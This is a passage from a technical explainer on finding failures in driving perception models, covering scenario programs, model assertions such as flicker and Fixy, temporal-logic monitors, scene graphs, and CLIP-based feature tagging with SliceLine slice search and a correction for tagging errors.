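More general systems skip Scenic and have a model write simulator code directly. *LychSim* (2026) reports that scenes planned by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 sometimes contained colliding objects or physically implausible layouts. By October, according to the review *Physical AI* (2026), general-purpose models could carry out every step of turning a real place into a simulated one. One system, WorldAgent, checks each construction step against the simulator's data. With GPT-6 Astra as its model, it reduced the worst overlap between objects to about a fifth of what direct prompting produced. Scenic's built-in requirements reject overlapping objects whether a person or a model wrote the program, which is one reason to have models write in a language like Scenic instead of writing simulator code directly.

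Chaudhary and colleagues found another reason: people have to check the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct test programs for every case in their study, after up to three revisions of the English descriptions. Programs in the researchers' specialised language were half as long as equivalent Python programs, which the researchers found hard to check.

A scenario program can help explain a detector's failures only through the features it varies, so those are the most important thing to check. In the programs by Kim and colleagues, any feature that the program's author left out took random values, so it could still appear in a rule. The system by Gao and colleagues instead uses fixed defaults for the weather, the map and the vehicle model, including a clear sky at noon, unless the description clearly mentions them. Fixed defaults make a test easy to repeat, but if every image shows a clear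 noon, no rule learned from those images can reveal that the detector fails in rain.

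## Can rules about a model's output reveal errors when the correct answer is unknown?

Images from a camera on a real road come without the ground truth that a simulator supplies for every image it renders. Assertions, which are rules about a model's output, can still reveal likely errors when they are violated. For example, if a detector reports a car in one frame of a video, nothing in the next and the same car in the one after, it has almost certainly missed the car once, because cars don't disappear for a thirtieth of a second.

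Assertions have found many errors, including some that a model made with high confidence and mistakes in human labels. But they can only detect inconsistent or implausible output, so they miss a plausible mistake that a detector repeats in every frame.

### Running an assertion on a five-frame track

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea from ordinary programming, where an assertion is a line of code that checks a condition the programmer expects to hold. Their version is any function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, with zero meaning that it found nothing wrong. A simple one for vanishing cars looks like this:

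```
function flicker(seen):
    score = 0
    for t from 2 to length(seen) - 1:
        if seen[t-1] and not seen[t] and seen[t+1]:
            score = score + 1
    return score
```

The input `seen` describes a track, which is the series of detections of one object over time. It records whether the detector found the car in each frame.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car detected? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
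| Left edge of the box, in pixels | 100 | 110 | – | 130 | 140 |

The function checks frames 2 to 4, since the first and last frames have a neighbour on only one side. Frames 2 and 4 pass because they have a box. Frame 3 has no box, but both of its neighbours do, so the function returns 1.

This function would have returned 0 if the detector had missed the car in two consecutive frames. OMG, Kang and colleagues' software library, therefore lets the developer set a minimum duration and flags any object that appears or disappears for less time than that. Its `flicker` assertion catches short gaps, and `appear` catches detections with no others close to them in time.

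Both require matching the boxes that belong to the same car. OMG gives each new box an identifier and keeps that identifier for as long as the box persists from frame to frame. If this matching fails, a car can seem to vanish even though the detector found it in every frame.

Other assertions need data from only one moment. `multibox` flags three boxes that overlap heavily, which usually means the detector has reported one vehicle three times. `agree` projects the 3D boxes from a lidar model onto the camera image and counts those that overlap no box from the camera model. If the two models' boxes don't match, at least one of the models is wrong.

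### How often the alarms were right

Kang and colleagues tested these assertions on a night-time video of a street and on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They drew 50 flagged cases at random for each assertion and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

| Assertion | What it flags | Model errors among 50 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| `flicker` | An object disappears briefly | 48 |
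| `appear` | An object appears only briefly | 44 |
| `multibox` | Three boxes overlap heavily | 50 |
| `agree` | Lidar and camera models disagree | 49 |

In the eight remaining cases for `flicker` and `appear`, the problem was how boxes were matched. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, including shared functions such as the one that computes overlap.

The figures measure the assertions' precision but not their recall, because the researchers did not count the errors the assertions missed. Estimating recall would require ground truth for a sample of the unflagged frames as well.

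Some of the flagged errors were ones that the usual alternative would miss. Uncertainty sampling sends people the cases in which the model is least confident, but assertions caught errors at about the 94th percentile of confidence among all boxes. (A missing box has no confidence, so for `flicker` the researchers averaged the values of the boxes around the gap.)

An assertion can sometimes supply a correction as well. In the five-frame track, averaging the boxes on either side of the gap puts the missing left edge at 120 pixels. Kang and colleagues retrained the street-video detector on 750 frames that had triggered `flicker`, with corrections of this kind, and 250 random frames. Its mean average precision (AP averaged over object classes) rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. On nuScenes, filling in camera boxes from the lidar model's predictions raised mean average precision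 from 10.6 to 14.1. The street-video detector had been trained on still photographs, so it had much to gain from video. A current detector would probably gain less.

Assertions can also help choose which images people should label. After each round of labelling and retraining, OMG counts how often each assertion fires and draws more images from those flagged by the assertions whose counts fell the most. It samples a quarter of each batch at random across all assertions so that none is neglected. On the street video, the detector reached a mean average precision of 62% with 40% fewer labels than with random or uncertainty sampling, though the researchers ran each trial only twice.

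### Learning which observations are improbable

A developer who writes assertions by hand has to anticipate each type of error and decide how severe it is. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) introduces Fixy, a system that replaces much of this work with statistics. The developer only names quantities to check, such as a box's volume or an object's speed, and Fixy learns from existing labels how common each value is for each class of object. A truck moving at 300 miles per hour would then count as unusual.

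Fixy scores a track by averaging the logarithms of its likelihoods. In the researchers' example, a detector reports a truck in two consecutive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the likelihoods of these values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

If the box had instead jumped at a speed with a likelihood of 0.01, the score would have been −2.18. Averaging makes the scores of long and short tracks comparable.

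Fixy can use the same score to find two kinds of error. To find objects that human annotators missed, it discards every track that contains a human label and ranks the rest from most to least plausible. A remaining box with the volume and motion of a truck is probably a truck that nobody labelled. To find the detector's errors, Fixy ranks the least plausible tracks first.

The researchers applied Fixy to 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft and to 13 of their own. Commercial suppliers had labelled and checked both sets, yet 32 of the Lyft scenes had missing labels. In the Lyft scenes, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked tracks per scene were real omissions, compared with 39% for a hand-written assertion whose alarms were sorted by the detector's confidence. In the researchers' own scenes, the figures were 76% and 71%.

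The Lyft figure covers only scenes where the researchers had found errors. In the other 14 scenes, every flagged track would presumably be a false alarm. If Fixy flagged ten tracks in each of those too, its overall precision would be about 48%, which is closer to what an auditor of the whole dataset should expect.

To measure recall, the researchers searched one 15-second scene exhaustively. They found 24 objects without labels, and Fixy had ranked 18 of them among the top ten tracks for their class. Fixy also found detector errors that the earlier assertions `flicker`, `appear` and `multibox` had missed. After the researchers removed everything those assertions had caught in five Lyft scenes, 82% of Fixy's top ten were real errors, compared with 42% for uncertainty sampling. Many of the errors Fixy found were unbroken tracks whose boxes overlapped from frame to frame but changed in unlikely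 ways.

However, Fixy treats the quantities as independent, and it learns from labels that may contain errors. It would also tend to give a low score to a real but very unusual vehicle, because it can't distinguish rare cases from errors.

### Writing requirements as formulas

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) reports that several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not classify the person consistently and so could not predict their path. A requirement that spans several frames would reveal this instability, which scoring each frame separately would miss, but the requirement has to be precise enough for a computer to check.

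Temporal logic provides a notation for such requirements. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Dokhanchi and colleagues designed a version for detectors in 2018, called Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which can refer to individual objects and to their classes and confidence scores. Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give this example:

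□ *x*. ∀*id*@*x*, (C(*x*, *id*) = Cyclist ∧ P(*x*, *id*) > 0.7) → □ *y*. (*x* ≤ *y* ∧ *y* ≤ *x* + 5 → C(*y*, *id*) = Cyclist ∧ P(*y*, *id*) > 0.6)

The square means "in this frame and every later one". The letters *x* and *y* store frame numbers, ∀*id*@*x* means "for every object in frame *x*", and C and P are an object's class and confidence. In English, whenever the detector labels an object a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must keep that label, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames.

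Hekmatnejad and colleagues list the detections from six frames of KITTI, another public driving dataset, made with the same type of detector that Kim and colleagues used. Applying the formula to object 2 gives the following result:

| Frame | Reported class | Confidence | Cyclist above 0.6? | True from here to frame 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | yes | no |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | no | no |
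| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | no | no |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | no | no |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | no | no |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.62 | yes | yes |

A monitor is a program that evaluates a formula on a stream of detections. The monitor by Hekmatnejad and colleagues fills in the last column from the bottom up. A condition holds from frame 4 onwards if it holds in frame 4 and from frame 5 onwards, so the monitor can use each frame's answer to work out the previous frame's. In frame 0, the confidence exceeds 0.7, which activates the requirement, but the last column contains "no", so the stream violates the formula. No later frame activates the requirement, because object 2 is never again classified as a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7.

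TQTL can also return a number that shows how badly a requirement failed. *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, Arizona State University's patent on the method, distinguishes comparisons that can only be true or false, such as those between classes, from comparisons on a scale. For example, a confidence of 0.57 could miss the threshold by just 0.03, and a developer may want to treat that miss differently from a change of class.

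Fainekos and colleagues found a violation of the same formula elsewhere in KITTI, where the detector reported no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. The stream satisfies their relaxed version, which accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. Relaxing a formula reduces alarms, but here it also permits the kind of switching between classes that Hekmatnejad and colleagues blame for the failure in Tempe. A developer has to decide whether the planning software can tolerate such switching.

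In 2019, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues applied TQTL to two popular detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of the researchers worked, the test used raw driving video without human labels. Missed and misclassified objects were the most common violations, and phantom objects were also frequent. In one case, the formula caught a detector that had misclassified a cyclist as a pedestrian. A person then worked out that this happened because the bicycle, seen from behind, was little more than a thin vertical line.

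### Adding space to the formulas

TQTL cannot describe how regions overlap. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added this ability in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), whose formulas can compute intersections, unions and areas of boxes. For example, an STPL formula can require a car's box to overlap its earlier position by at least 10%, so a box that jumps across the image violates the formula.

Spatial conditions can also distinguish legitimate disappearances from errors. One formula applies when an object detected with high confidence, far from the edges of the image, is missing from the next frame. It requires another object's box to overlap the place where the missing object was. A car that passes behind a lorry meets this requirement, but one that vanishes from an empty road does not. The simple `flicker` function above would flag both cases if the car returned one frame later.

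The researchers used this formula to check KITTI's human labels, which record how heavily each object is occluded. They found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. In a recording of 390 images, the monitor flagged three frames in under two seconds. In each, a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" in the previous frame to "largely occluded".

Monitoring time grows quickly when a formula compares several objects. With five objects in a frame and three object variables in the formula, the monitor has to test 5³ = 125 combinations. Some STPL formulas would take impractically long to check, so the researchers identified a restricted set for which the time grows only polynomially. Their monitor works on recordings, whereas *PerceMon* (2021) evaluates formulas in a similar logic while the system is running. PerceMon's developers tested it with the driving simulator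 CARLA.

### Scenes as graphs

Formulas about many objects are hard to read. A scene graph shows the same information in a diagram, where each object is a node and each spatial relation, such as "left of", is an edge. *NuScenes-SpatialQA* (2025) builds such graphs from the labelled 3D boxes in nuScenes. Each node stores an object's position, size and category, and each edge stores the distance and direction between two objects. If a van is 10 metres ahead of the camera and 2 metres to the left, and a cyclist is 18 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left, the edge between them records that the cyclist is 8 metres further ahead, 1 metre further left and about 8.1 metres from the van. A developer can then choose thresholds that turn these numbers into words such as "near" or "ahead of".

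*Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) uses a graph as a rule. The developer draws a graph of the objects, relations and ranges of values that a scene should have, and a monitor checks whether the current scene matches it. The paper argues that regulators and engineers can discuss the graph without specialist training.

Graphs can also group test inputs. S3C, a 2024 framework by Woodlief, Toledo, Elbaum and Dwyer, reduces each sensor input to a scene graph and treats inputs with the same simplified graph as one class. A developer can then see which arrangements of vehicles and lanes a dataset contains and which it lacks. In a simulator study of camera-based driving systems, S3C separated the classes of inputs that cause failures better than existing techniques did. Even when no assertion has fired, a graph can therefore describe the conditions in which failures occur, such as when a vehicle is close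 ahead in the same lane. The researchers also tried S3C on public recordings from real roads and found both promise and shortcomings.

On a real road, a perception model has to produce the graph, so a car that the model misses is also missing from the graph. Woodlief notes in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data* that many automated checks of driving systems rely on such internal representations. Ready-made tools are also scarce. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) attributes this to different tasks needing different objects and relations.

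### Errors that pass and real events that fail

If the detector never reports a pedestrian, there is no track for `flicker` to check. `flicker` also finds no error if the detector labels a parked lorry as a building in every frame. Comparing sensors can expose such errors, but only if the other sensor's model gets the object right. Fixy's learned likelihoods catch some stable errors in which the object has an unusual size or speed. An error that is both stable and plausible passes every check described so far.

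A violation also doesn't show what caused it. In the six KITTI frames above, the large box around the cyclist changes class between frames 1 and 2, which is a real classification error. In frame 4, however, the box labelled as object 2 is much narrower and almost coincides with the pedestrian who was object 3 one frame earlier. The detector missed the cyclist, and the pedestrian received the cyclist's number. The table shows the same "no" for both frames, although a developer would have to fix a different part of the system for each.

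Semantic features can narrow down the cause. A developer could record the weather, distance and occlusion for each frame, label a frame "incorrect" when an assertion fires, and search for rules as Kim and colleagues did. This would require no ground truth, but the rules would describe where the assertion fires, which may differ from where the detector fails. For example, if fog makes a detector miss distant cars completely, while low sun makes it lose them for a frame at a time, `flicker` would fire in low sun but not in fog, and the rules would miss the failures caused by fog.

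Real events can break a rule too. Fixy found a motorcycle close to the test car that was visible for less than a second because other vehicles blocked the view. The annotators and an internal audit had both missed it. A rule that rejects every short track could discard this detection. Kang and colleagues did not use `flicker` on nuScenes because its labelled frames are half a second apart. Two cars approaching each other at a combined speed of 30 metres per second are 15 metres closer by the next frame, so a car can easily appear or disappear between frames.

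Sometimes the correct behaviour is a matter of opinion. One STPL formula flags a car when another car hides it and its 3D box therefore contains no lidar points. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that a good tracker may correctly keep the box, since the hidden car is still there.

### Monitors in 2025 and 2026

Newer driving systems often combine perception and planning in one model, which may output a planned path without bounding boxes. Some of these models also output their reasoning as text. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) introduces a new kind of assertion that compares this text with the planned path. If the text includes yielding to a pedestrian but the path continues at full speed, a monitor can detect an error without knowing the correct manoeuvre. If the model overlooks the pedestrian in both, the text and path agree and the monitor does not detect the error.

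*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses formulas that refer to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents its input, instead of named objects. It argues that the extra perception models needed to obtain names introduce their own errors. However, it concedes that two inputs with similar embeddings may still differ in a way that matters to the requirement. A violation is also harder to interpret, since "too far from this region of the embedding space" is much less informative to a developer than "the cyclist became a pedestrian".

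Language models can also make formal requirements easier to use by translating them from plain English. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* for combining language models with conventional monitors, because the models translate well but still make mistakes and offer no guarantees. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

A small mistake in translating a requirement into a formula can change the verdict. "The object must have a class within one second" needs the operator "eventually", while "the object must have a class for one second" needs "always". A new object that receives its class after half a second and keeps it satisfies the first requirement but violates the second. A developer who can't read the formula can still catch the mistake by running the formula on a few short, invented tracks for which the right verdict is obvious.

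## How can unlabelled photographs be given reliable features?

Public driving datasets usually include boxes around the cars and pedestrians, but seldom record semantic features such as what each pedestrian is wearing or whether the picture is sharp. A developer can have a vision-language model fill in these values. Gannamaneni and colleagues did this for pedestrians in three datasets, and found that the tags were wrong often enough to distort the detector's error rates. They also derived a correction, which works well if the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but can mislead badly if both models tend to fail on the same images.

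### Choosing the vocabulary

A tagger needs a list of features to look for. Safety engineers already write such lists when they define an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system should work. Standards are increasing demand for these lists. The main one for machine learning in cars is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024).

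*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a traffic-sign detector. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across all these conditions. The developers must also collect data for every viable combination and report any part of the domain where the detector falls short.

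The six features allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 cases to cover, more than the roughly 52,000 photographs in the example. Some combinations won't occur in practice, however. The developers had too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones. They found the shortage only because they knew how hard it was raining in each photograph.

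*Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) simplifies a list of pedestrian features that other researchers had drawn up for automated driving. The simplified list covers gender, age, skin colour, hair colour, clothing colour and details such as hats and eyeglasses. Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) use a shorter list that adds blur, size and occlusion. A tagger assigns all of these features by appearance, so "young" means only that the person looks young.

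As with a scenario program, rules can only use the features on the list. Methods such as Domino and Spotlight avoid this limit by grouping errors without a list, but then someone has to work out what the errors in a group have in common.

### How CLIP assigns a tag

Both studies used CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder that turns images into embeddings and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. Agreement between embeddings is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

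To tag pedestrians, Gannamaneni and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They cut each pedestrian out of the photograph using the dataset's own bounding box, and padded the crop to a square so that CLIP wouldn't distort it.
2. They discarded the smallest pedestrians, whose features even a person could not make out.
3. For each feature, they wrote a text for every possible value, such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person".
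4. CLIP compared the crop with each text, and the best match became the tag.

CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100, because the raw values lie close together. A function called softmax then converts them into shares that add up to 100%. Similarities of 0.26 for "young" and 0.24 for "old" become 88% and 12%. Because the shares only compare the texts with each other, a crop too dark to show anyone's age still gets one of the two tags, possibly with a high share.

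The wording of the texts also affects the quality of the tags. In the 2023 study, Gannamaneni and colleagues first used one text per value, including negative texts such as "a photo of a person not wearing eyeglasses". They then tried several wordings for each value, replacing "person" with "man", "woman", "guy" or "lady", and averaged the results. This improved nearly all the tags on a collection of celebrity portraits. CLIP did worse on street scenes, where people were often partly hidden, badly lit or in unusual poses.

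### Searching the combinations

Once every pedestrian has a row of tags and a record of whether the detector found them, the photographs are no longer needed for the search. What remains is a table, and database researchers already had methods for finding error slices in tables. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe the one that Gannamaneni and colleagues chose. It gives each slice a score:

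score = α × (slice's error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of all cases / number of cases in the slice − 1)

The first part raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for a small slice. The weight α balances the two, and Gannamaneni and colleagues set it to 0.95. In the earlier test set with 200 errors in 1,000 scenes, the rule about near cars in the early morning picked out 100 scenes with 60 errors, so its score is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.45. A rule that picks out five scenes, all of them errors, scores 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 199 = −6.15. The rule "any scene" always scores 0, and SliceLine returns only slices that score higher.

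SliceLine scores single conditions first, then pairs, then larger combinations. With 30 features of four values each, there are about seven million combinations of four conditions, so it has to skip most of them. It can skip them because adding a condition never adds cases or errors to a slice. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 scenes are foggy and 12 of those are errors. "Foggy and at night" can then contain at most 50 scenes and 12 errors. By default, a slice must contain at least 1% of the data and no fewer than 32 cases. The highest possible score for this slice is therefore −0.68, from 12 errors in 32 scenes. SliceLine can discard it and all narrower slices within it, such as "foggy, at night and near", without counting their scenes.

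SliceLine also discards any slice whose best possible score is too low for the current list of top slices. Neither shortcut can remove a slice that belongs on the list, so the search is exact. A decision tree is built one split at a time without revising earlier splits, and its groups can't overlap as SliceLine's slices can. Sagadeeva and Boehm searched a table of 192 million rows for combinations of up to six conditions in 42 minutes on a small cluster of computers.

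Gannamaneni and colleagues did not use the shortcuts. They considered at most two conditions at a time, so nine features with two values each gave only 162 slices, few enough to score them all.

### Correcting for wrong tags

Wrong tags make a weakness look milder than it is. Suppose a detector often misses people with umbrellas, and the tagger marks some people as having umbrellas when they don't. The detector finds most of those people, which lowers the error rate of the tagged group. The tagger also overlooks some umbrellas, and the people carrying them raise the error rate of the untagged group.

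If a developer knows how often the tags are wrong, simple algebra can undo this mixing. Let *p* be the share of positive tags that are right and *q* the share of negative tags that are right. Let *x* be the detector's true error rate on people with umbrellas and *y* its rate on everyone else. Now assume that the detector does equally well on people with umbrellas whether or not the tagger noticed the umbrella, and likewise for people without one. This is the independence assumption, and it gives two equations for the error rates the developer observes:

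observed rate for positive tags = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

observed rate for negative tags = (1 − *q*) × *x* + *q* × *y*

Solving them for *x* gives the corrected error rate:

*x* = (*q* × rate for positive tags − (1 − *p*) × rate for negative tags) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

Suppose that 60% of positive tags and 95% of negative tags are right, and that the observed error rates are 30% and 5%. Then

*x* = (0.95 × 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.05) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.265 / 0.55 ≈ 0.48

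The detector misses about 48% of people with umbrellas, although the observed figure was 30%. The same equations give *y* ≈ 3%.

The denominator *p* + *q* − 1, called the tag's separation here, measures how informative the tag is. In the example, 60% of people with a positive tag have an umbrella, compared with 5% of people with a negative one, so the separation is 55 percentage points. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the true gap between *x* and *y* equals the observed gap divided by the separation. An observed gap of 25 points therefore becomes a true gap of about 45. If the separation is close to zero, the tag contains almost no information about the feature, and the division turns small random variations in the data into huge gaps. The method discards such slices as invalid.

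To estimate *p* and *q*, the researchers checked 60 crops by hand for each tag. Checking 60 more for every pair of tags would have taken too long, so they combined the two single-feature corrections, which assumes that mistakes in the two tags are unrelated. They ran the search once with observed error rates and once with corrected ones, then merged the two lists of results.

### When the independence assumption fails

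Images that confuse a tagger often also confuse a detector. For example, CLIP might tag people sitting under a café parasol as having an umbrella, and the detector might miss the same people because the parasol hides them. The table shows two situations that would produce the same observed error rates in a set of 1,000 pedestrians.

| Group | People | Errors if the assumption holds | Errors if parasols confuse both models |
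|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, positive tag | 60 | 29 | 20 |
| No umbrella, positive tag | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| Umbrella, negative tag | 45 | 22 | 15 |
| No umbrella, negative tag | 855 | 23 | 30 |

In both columns, the detector makes 30 errors on the 100 people with positive tags and 45 on the 900 with negative tags, so the correction gives 48% for both. But in the last column, the detector misses only 35 of the 105 people with umbrellas, or 33%. The corrected figure is too high because the correction attributes errors caused by parasols to umbrellas.

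The corrected error rate on people with umbrellas can also be lower than the true one, for example if the tagger mainly misses umbrellas in the dark, where the detector also does worst. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive an exact formula with extra terms for both effects. They report that the assumption did not always hold in their experiments, but they left out the extra terms because estimating them would take extensive manual work.

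A developer can avoid the assumption for a single feature by checking tags separately for the detector's errors and its successes. In the last column, they would find umbrellas in 20 of the 30 errors with positive tags and 15 of the 45 errors with negative tags. They would also find umbrellas in 40 successes with positive tags and 30 with negative tags, which gives the true error rate of 35 out of 105. The successes with negative tags are hard to sample because only 30 of the 855 involve an umbrella. A random sample of 60 would contain about two of these, and a reliable estimate would need a sample of several hundred.

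### Two tests with known answers

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew every true value. They generated tables with 200,000 rows and nine features, made errors more likely for certain values, and then corrupted the tags at three levels. They repeated this 100 times at each level of corruption. About 30 of the 162 possible slices were truly weak.

When at least 80% of the tags were right, the search found nearly the same slices with or without the correction. At the medium level, where 40% to 70% of tags were right, the observed error rates differed much less between groups than the true ones did, and the corrected rates were close to the true ones or somewhat too high. At the worst level, the uncorrected search found only a few of the weak slices, while the merged list included most of them along with some false ones.

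The result at the worst level is less impressive than it seems. At that level, *p* lay between 10% and 40% and *q* between 30% and 60%, so the separation was never above zero. The feature was generally more common among negative tags than among positive ones. Dividing by a negative separation corrects this reversal, provided the developer knows how often the tags are wrong. A real tagger that often mistags a feature is more likely to have a separation near zero, which no formula can correct. The artificial data also left out correlations between the tagger's mistakes and the detector's, which are the main danger in practice.

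The second test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 portraits of celebrities for which annotators had recorded 40 attributes. The model under test was an image classifier that had to recognise each portrait as a person. It succeeded on 94.4% of them. Many of the errors were portraits that it classified as an "artifact", probably because it responded to a hat instead of the face. All of the seven highest-ranked slices involve hats:

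| People wearing hats who are also … | Observed error rate | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| beardless | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| female | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| without eyeglasses | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| without a goatee | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| not bald | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The correction removed most of the error in the observed rate for women in hats. For beardless people, the corrected rate was as far above the true rate as the observed rate had been below it, and for people who weren't smiling, the corrected rate was further from the truth than the observed one. On average, the observed rates were off by 16 percentage points and the corrected rates by 10. Six of the seven corrected rates were too high. The researchers argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it. This is reasonable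 when the aim is to flag possible weaknesses, but a developer with a limited budget could still spend it on the wrong slice.

The correction had less effect on which slices the search found. The uncorrected search ranked the same seven slices second to eighth. Its top-ranked slice was people with hats and pale skin, a feature CLIP tags so poorly that the corrected search discarded the slice as invalid.

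The seven slices also represent fewer than seven separate findings, since most people in hats are neither bald nor wearing a goatee. The true figures imply that the classifier failed on about a third of men in hats and 69% of women in hats. A developer could reasonably conclude that the classifier has trouble with hats, especially on women.

### Pedestrians on roads and railways

The researchers then applied the method to three pedestrian-detection models. Faster R-CNN draws boxes, while SETR and Panoptic-FCN mark the pixels that belong to each class or object. The researchers tested the models on BDD100K, a set of dashcam images with many night scenes; Cityscapes, which shows streets in German cities; and RailSem19, which shows views from trains and trams. They scored each model only on the pedestrians it should have detected, because scoring false detections would have required a vocabulary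 for everything a model might misclassify as a person.

No true features were available here, only the hand-checked samples. They imply the following separations:

| Feature | BDD100K | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Age | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Skin colour | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Clothing brightness | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Blur | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

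CLIP's quality on one dataset is a poor guide to its quality on another. The tags for blur were nearly useless on BDD100K and fairly good on RailSem19, while those for age and skin colour were better on BDD100K. The weakest slices that the search reported often depend on the weakest tags:

| Model and dataset | Overall error rate | Largest of the top five slices | Worst of the top five slices |
|---|---|---|---|
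| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | Not blurry: 12.6% | Occluded and not blurry: 22.1% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark skin: 5.9% | Adult with dark skin: 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young: 86.6% | Young with dark skin: 100% |

All five top slices on BDD100K include the tag "not blurry", but this is weak evidence that the detector has particular trouble with sharp pictures, because the tag was right only 48% of the time. Its separation is 0.19, so the correction multiplies any observed gap by more than five. That separation is estimated from 60 crops per tag, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.36, so the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 3 to 50. Occlusion is the more credible part of the worst slice, because its values came from BDD100K's own labels instead of CLIP.

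On Cityscapes, all five slices involve dark skin. If that is right, the model is less safe for people with dark skin than for others, so the finding deserves a careful check. In the hand-checked sample, only 55% of the people tagged as having dark skin actually had it. Some of the others may have been standing in shadow, which could cause CLIP to tag their skin as dark and also make them harder for SETR to detect. In that case the correction would overshoot, as it did with the parasols. A developer should check the skin-colour tags by hand, separately for errors and successes, before estimating the size of the difference. The overall error rate of 1.5% is also optimistic, because the test included Cityscapes' training images.

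The correction gives an impossible result on the railway dataset. The paper's table lists an error rate of 100% for the 173 pedestrians tagged as young with dark skin, but the listed difference from the average implies 110%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so either the estimated tag quality or one of the independence assumptions must be wrong. Both tags are weak on this dataset, and combining two corrections compounds their errors. The pattern for "young" alone is more believable, though only 42% of the people with that tag were young.

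### Have newer taggers solved the problem?

CLIP dates from 2021, and much stronger models now exist. Gannamaneni and colleagues preferred CLIP partly because it needs less computing power than the larger models in related methods such as *HiBug2* (2025). Among current systems, *X-World* (2026) uses a general vision-language model mainly for labels that describe the whole scene, such as weather and road surface, and specialised perception networks for traffic participants. *M4World* (2026) instead crops each nearby object, as Gannamaneni and colleagues did, and has Qwen3-VL describe its appearance, size and state in words. It takes the weather and time of day from the first frame of each clip, so the tags would miss rain that begins later.

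Taggers can have difficulty even with weather. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tested them on photographs from northern Europe with known weather for every frame. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL recognised light fog in 56% of the daytime images that showed it, but only 9% of the night-time ones. Two other models recognised it in 4% and 5% of the night-time ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs show light fog at night. At a rate of 9%, the tagger would mark only 18 of them as foggy. If the minimum slice size were 1%, or 100 photographs, the search would never consider "foggy and at night", however badly the detector performed on those photographs.

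Finer details may be harder still. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) points out that earlier work focused on broad conditions such as weather and lighting, but driving systems also need information about road geometry, markings and surface condition. It cites augmented reality research in which vision-language models struggled with fine-grained attributes.

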